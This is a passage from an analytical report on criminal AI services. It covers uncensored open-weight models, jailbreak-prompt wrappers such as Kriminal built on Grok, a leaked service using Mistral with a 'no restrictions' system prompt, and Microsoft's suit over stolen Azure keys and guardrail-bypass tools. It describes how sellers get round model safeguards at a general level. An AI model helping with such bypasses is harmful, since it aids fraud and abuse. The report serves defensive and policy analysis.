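These figures measure supply better than criminal demand. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* points out that they do not show how many people downloaded the models. One person or automated system may download the same model many times, and many people want uncensored models for fiction, role-play or security research. ThreatDown's heading, "Millions of malicious models", overstates the number, because the company counted only thousands. The word "malicious" is also unsupported, because the company relied on the publishers' labels.

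*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a higher count, more than 11,000, from almost a year earlier. The study started with a small set of known uncensored models and datasets, then used machine learning to find others through the links between them. This method can find models that lack an obvious label, which probably explains much of the difference. The study also found uncensored models in hundreds of malicious applications. That is better evidence of misuse than a download count, though the applications included erotic role-play as well as tools for writing malicious code. One model had more than 19 million installs, so a few popular models may account for much of any install total.

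ThreatDown suggests that a criminal choosing between GhostGPT, at $50 a week, and a free model that runs offline "has an easy decision". That may be right for people who can set up a model and own a suitable computer. Others may still pay for a web page where they only have to type a question, and some sellers rely on customers not knowing what they are paying for.

### The leaked service

The clearest example is the service whose source code leaked, which had more than 4,000 registered users and about 200 buyers among them. Positive Technologies and ITMO University's AI Talent Hub published their analysis of it in December 2026, in a larger study called *ИИ и кибербезопасность — 2027* ("AI and Cybersecurity 2027"). About 50 authors worked on the study for several months, according to Positive Technologies' *ИИ в кибербезе* (2026).

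The seller had promised an unrestricted hacking AI that could scan ports and create polymorphic viruses. Port scanning checks which services on a computer accept network connections. A polymorphic virus changes its code as it spreads, which makes it harder for antivirus software to recognise. The analysts found neither function in the service.

Instead they found an open-weight Mistral model that based its answers on publicly available articles on cybersecurity. Its system prompt told it to act like an AI without restrictions. According to Коммерсантъ, the service actually just retold public material. An inexperienced buyer might not have noticed, because a language model can write a believable report of a port scan without scanning anything.

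CNews tagged its article on the study "Mistral-7B". If that was the model, buyers were paying for a small model from 2023 that they could have run on a good home computer, and they could also have read the articles for free.

The study found that sellers charged $60 to $700 for services of this kind, while CNews puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month. If each of the 200 buyers paid once at the study's prices, the service earned $12,000 to $140,000. This is only a rough range because Positive Technologies' summary does not give the service's price.

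Leaked source code is the best evidence in any of these cases. Kriminal's website code showed only the part of the service that reached a visitor's browser, while a full copy of the source can also show that an advertised function does not exist. A leaked copy may still be old or incomplete, and outsiders would find it hard to check the finding because the summary does not name the service. Positive Technologies sells security products, but that is little reason to doubt this result, because the result makes criminal AI look less dangerous than its sellers claim.

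## How AI companies and hosting platforms respond

### What closed after the Indiana study

Five of the nine services that Lin and colleagues obtained in 2023 had stopped working by March 2024. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT ended because OpenAI withdrew the two Davinci models they depended on. OpenAI was retiring old models, not acting against the sellers. The other two, BadGPT and EscapeGPT, went offline when their websites shut down. EscapeGPT's seller had announced the closure without giving a reason, so the hosting company probably did not force it.

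Of the four surviving services, FreedomGPT used a downloadable model, while CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT relied on jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's work on blocking jailbreaks had evidently not shut down these three, although they may not have been very useful to buyers. In the researchers' tests, only 29% of CodeGPT's coding answers and 11% of MakerGPT's compiled, and XXXGPT did even worse.

The advertisements outlasted the products. Of the 25 listings, 24 were still up in March 2024, so a buyer could find WolfGPT on sale after its model had gone. New sellers also kept arriving, and by June 2024 the researchers had identified seven newer services, most of them on Hack Forums and BreachForums.

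The researchers had also reported the free chatbots to the two platforms that hosted them, FlowGPT in October 2023 and Poe in November. By March 2024, 38 of the 125 chatbots on Poe (30%) and 10 of the 73 on FlowGPT (14%) were no longer available. Poe had asked the researchers for the chatbots' names, while FlowGPT never replied, so the difference may mean that Poe acted on the report. But the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports caused the removals. Members also delete their own chatbots, and a count of ordinary chatbots that disappeared over the same months would have helped to separate the two causes.

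Poe enforced its rules inconsistently. XXXGPT's seller ran a demonstration account there that broke them, and the account stayed open from July 2023 until at least March 2024.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of resellers that it calls Storm-2139. The suit, filed in a federal court in Virginia against ten unidentified people, became public on 10 January 2025. Masada announced the case for Microsoft in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* and said the company had already revoked the group's access and added safeguards.

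According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used stolen API keys to access the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's announcements say that members collected customers' exposed login details from public websites. The group wrote software to get around the guardrails, ran relay servers that passed requests to the models, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden material.

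Storm-2139's main product was images, and Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful ones, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Its business therefore differed from that of the hacking chatbots, but it shows on a larger scale how a trade in hijacked keys works. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users.

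In February 2025 Microsoft named four people: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. The claims against them are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft also identified a defendant in Illinois but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It kept the right to sue again. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to police and prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

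The complaint also suggests that one provider may be unable to stop such a group alone. It alleges that Yuen's relay software was built to use Google's cloud service with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that Krysiak and Tấn had versions that worked with several other companies' models. Even if Microsoft cancelled every stolen key to its own service, these relays could still use other companies' models.

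#### What the lawsuit achieved

The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Members then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, accusing others. One email mentioned a relay with more than 3,500 users, but the figure is poorly sourced because it came from someone making accusations.

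This reaction is good evidence that members were frightened, and Microsoft presents it as proof of a powerful deterrent, but it does not show how much stolen access they sold afterwards. Microsoft does report a change in activity for another case, in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations up to June 2026. It says that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it sued Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. In the same list, Microsoft also says that its action against Storm-2139 cut off the group's revenue, but gives no figures.

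The entry does not mention an arrest or a judgment either. This is some evidence that there had been none, because the same list reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two phishing-kit cases. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page tracking the lawsuit, shows no outcome. Its title refers only to the unidentified defendants, and the page does not explain what happened to the claims against the four named people.

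### Google and Xanthorox

Xanthorox, the supposedly self-hosted service, depended partly on Google's Gemini. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that it relied on jailbroken commercial APIs and on open-source connectors that let a model operate other software. Tom's Hardware, reporting on Google's findings, names Gemini as one of the models it used. Ciancaglini and Sancho had reached much the same conclusion in a separate analysis, which described Xanthorox as a Gemini model that had been fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose).

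Google says it disables the projects and accounts of people who misuse its models, and uses what it learns to improve its filters and models. Losing an account could hurt a service like Xanthorox more than an ordinary wrapper. Google's customers who fine-tune Gemini do so on its servers and never receive the parameters, so a seller whose account was closed would also lose the extra training it had paid for. The seller would keep its own customers and the open-source connectors, which it could attach to another provider's model.

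A seller can also open another account with the same provider. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes automated systems that register accounts in bulk, use up their free trials and move on to new ones. Banning these accounts one at a time may raise the seller's costs only slightly. The provider would do better to find what the accounts have in common, such as a payment method or a repeated system prompt, and use that to block new ones as they appear.

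Ciancaglini and Sancho describe cancelling an API key as a "kill switch" for malicious programs that carry the key with them and use it to request code from a model. A chatbot service is easier to restore because its key normally sits on the seller's server, where the seller can replace it without customers noticing. Malicious programs are also starting to get around cancelled keys. Google found that PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, can receive new Gemini keys from its operators after infecting a phone.

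### Could anyone shut Kriminal down?

ThreatDown argued that Kriminal would be hard to close because it rented every part of its service from a different company. Google Cloud hosted the website, Cloudflare carried its traffic, and NowPayments accepted cryptocurrency without checking customers' identities. Each company knew only its own part, so Cloudflare could see the traffic without knowing its purpose, and NowPayments couldn't tell what a payment was for. Closing Kriminal would therefore take about a dozen complaints, each to a different company.

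This argument is weakest for xAI, the supplier that mattered most. ThreatDown itself found that Kriminal added the same system prompt, which contained the service's name, to every request. If Grok handled most of the requests, xAI presumably received that prompt thousands of times, along with what the customers asked for. It could probably have found the account by searching for the name. xAI could not see who the customers were or how they had paid, but it did not need to know either to close the account.

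All this is an inference from how wrappers work, and it assumes that xAI kept the requests and looked through them. Some providers agree with business customers not to store their requests. The operators could also have reworded the instructions, though they would still have needed text with the same effect. Requests sent through OpenRouter would be harder to identify, because they would reach the model's host from OpenRouter's account, mixed with those of lawful customers, and the host would need OpenRouter's help to separate them. Kriminal used OpenRouter for its specialised models and may have used it for Claude too.

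ThreatDown also understates what the other suppliers could find out. An employee of NowPayments or Google Cloud could learn what Kriminal was selling just by opening its homepage. Once ThreatDown had published the list of suppliers, each could read about the whole operation.

xAI had clear grounds to act. Its acceptable use policy for Grok, updated on 14 August 2026, bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" and separately bans reselling what users send to Grok or what it produces, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). When that article appeared on 19 August, the companies had not said publicly whether they had taken any action against the accounts behind Kriminal.

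If xAI did close the account, Kriminal would have been unable to answer most prompts, but perhaps not for long. Its operators already had an account with OpenRouter, which offers many models, and could have moved their customers to one of those. One provider can interrupt a service like this, but several have to recognise the same customer to keep it closed.

### Comparing four measures

Providers can patch jailbreaks, ban accounts, sue sellers, or press hosting and payment companies to drop them. The table compares how much each measure affects a wrapper that uses the seller's own account, a service that runs on stolen keys, and a downloaded open-weight model. The entries are inferences from the cases above.

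| Measure | Wrapper | Stolen API key | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching jailbreaks | Yes, until the seller finds a new prompt | Partly: the key still works, but the model refuses more | No |
| Banning accounts or cancelling keys | Yes, until the seller opens another account | Yes, but only that key | No |
| Suing sellers | Yes, if the provider can identify them | Yes, with stronger legal grounds | Rarely |
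| Pressing hosts and payment firms | Closes the shop, but leaves the model account open | Closes the shop, but leaves the key working | Closes a paid service, but does not affect private use |

#### Patching jailbreaks

A patch can affect every wrapper that uses the same trick, including those the provider does not know about. Lin and colleagues published the 182 jailbreak prompts they had collected, partly so that providers could add them to their filters and training. Anyone else can also use the published prompts, but most were already visible on public pages. Providers do not expect patches to stop every jailbreak. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as saying in January 2026 that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses".

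#### Banning accounts

Providers can ban accounts quickly and without going to court. This is simple when a wrapper's seller holds the account, but harder when the API key is stolen, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. The provider then has to cancel the key, tell the customer and issue a new one. Until somebody notices the theft, the customer may be paying for the thief's requests.

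#### Suing sellers

A lawsuit is slow, but it can uncover information that a ban cannot. Microsoft first sued unknown persons, then learned several of their names through its investigation and the court process. It also had strong legal grounds, including a claim under the main American anti-hacking law, because the defendants had allegedly used stolen keys to enter its computers. A provider suing the operators of an ordinary wrapper might have to rely more on their breach of its terms of service. The maker of an open-weight model would have even weaker grounds, because the seller runs the model without using the maker's computers. Prosecutors could still charge that seller with helping fraud or hacking, whichever model the service used.

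Lawsuits are also too expensive to bring against most sellers in this market. Kriminal, for example, probably earned far less than a federal lawsuit costs.

#### Pressing hosts and payment firms

Lin and colleagues thought that people had overlooked the payment and web hosting services that sellers of malicious LLM services use. The shops for XXXGPT, WormGPT and FraudGPT used the payment systems Sellix and BTCPay Server, and BLACKHATGPT's website was on Netlify, an ordinary web host. The shops for XXXGPT, WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still open in June 2024.

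This is the only one of the four measures that regularly reaches sellers who run a downloaded model, because they still need a shop and a way to take payment. It also reaches people who take the money and deliver nothing. But sellers can move. Anyone can install BTCPay Server, which is free software, so there may be no payment company to complain to, only whoever hosts that copy. Many sellers also do business through Telegram, so losing a website matters less to them.

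### Restricting uncensored models

The four measures do little about a person who downloads an uncensored model and runs it at home. Lin and colleagues proposed that companies act earlier, by releasing models with strong guardrails by default and giving access to uncensored ones mainly to vetted organisations or for specific research projects.

Providers can restrict or withdraw a model that stays on their servers. OpenAI could have restricted the Davinci models in 2023, and when it withdrew them, the services that used them stopped. A platform can do the same with an open-weight model it hosts. FlowGPT let members build chatbots on Pygmalion-13B without clear rules for its use, and it could have removed the model for everyone who relied on the site to run it.

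The proposal would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. If Hugging Face deleted every model labelled "uncensored", those copies would still work and people could share them elsewhere. Anyone with the right skills could also make new ones from ordinary open-weight models, as somebody made FreedomGPT's model from Llama 2. An effective restriction would therefore have to cover ordinary open-weight models too, which would seriously burden the many people who use them lawfully.

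Restrictions on future releases could still make a difference. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged at the end of 2025 that no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the fine-tuned Gemini behind Xanthorox. If makers published fewer open-weight models, or found a way to make guardrails hard to remove, the models already in circulation would keep working but would fall further behind.
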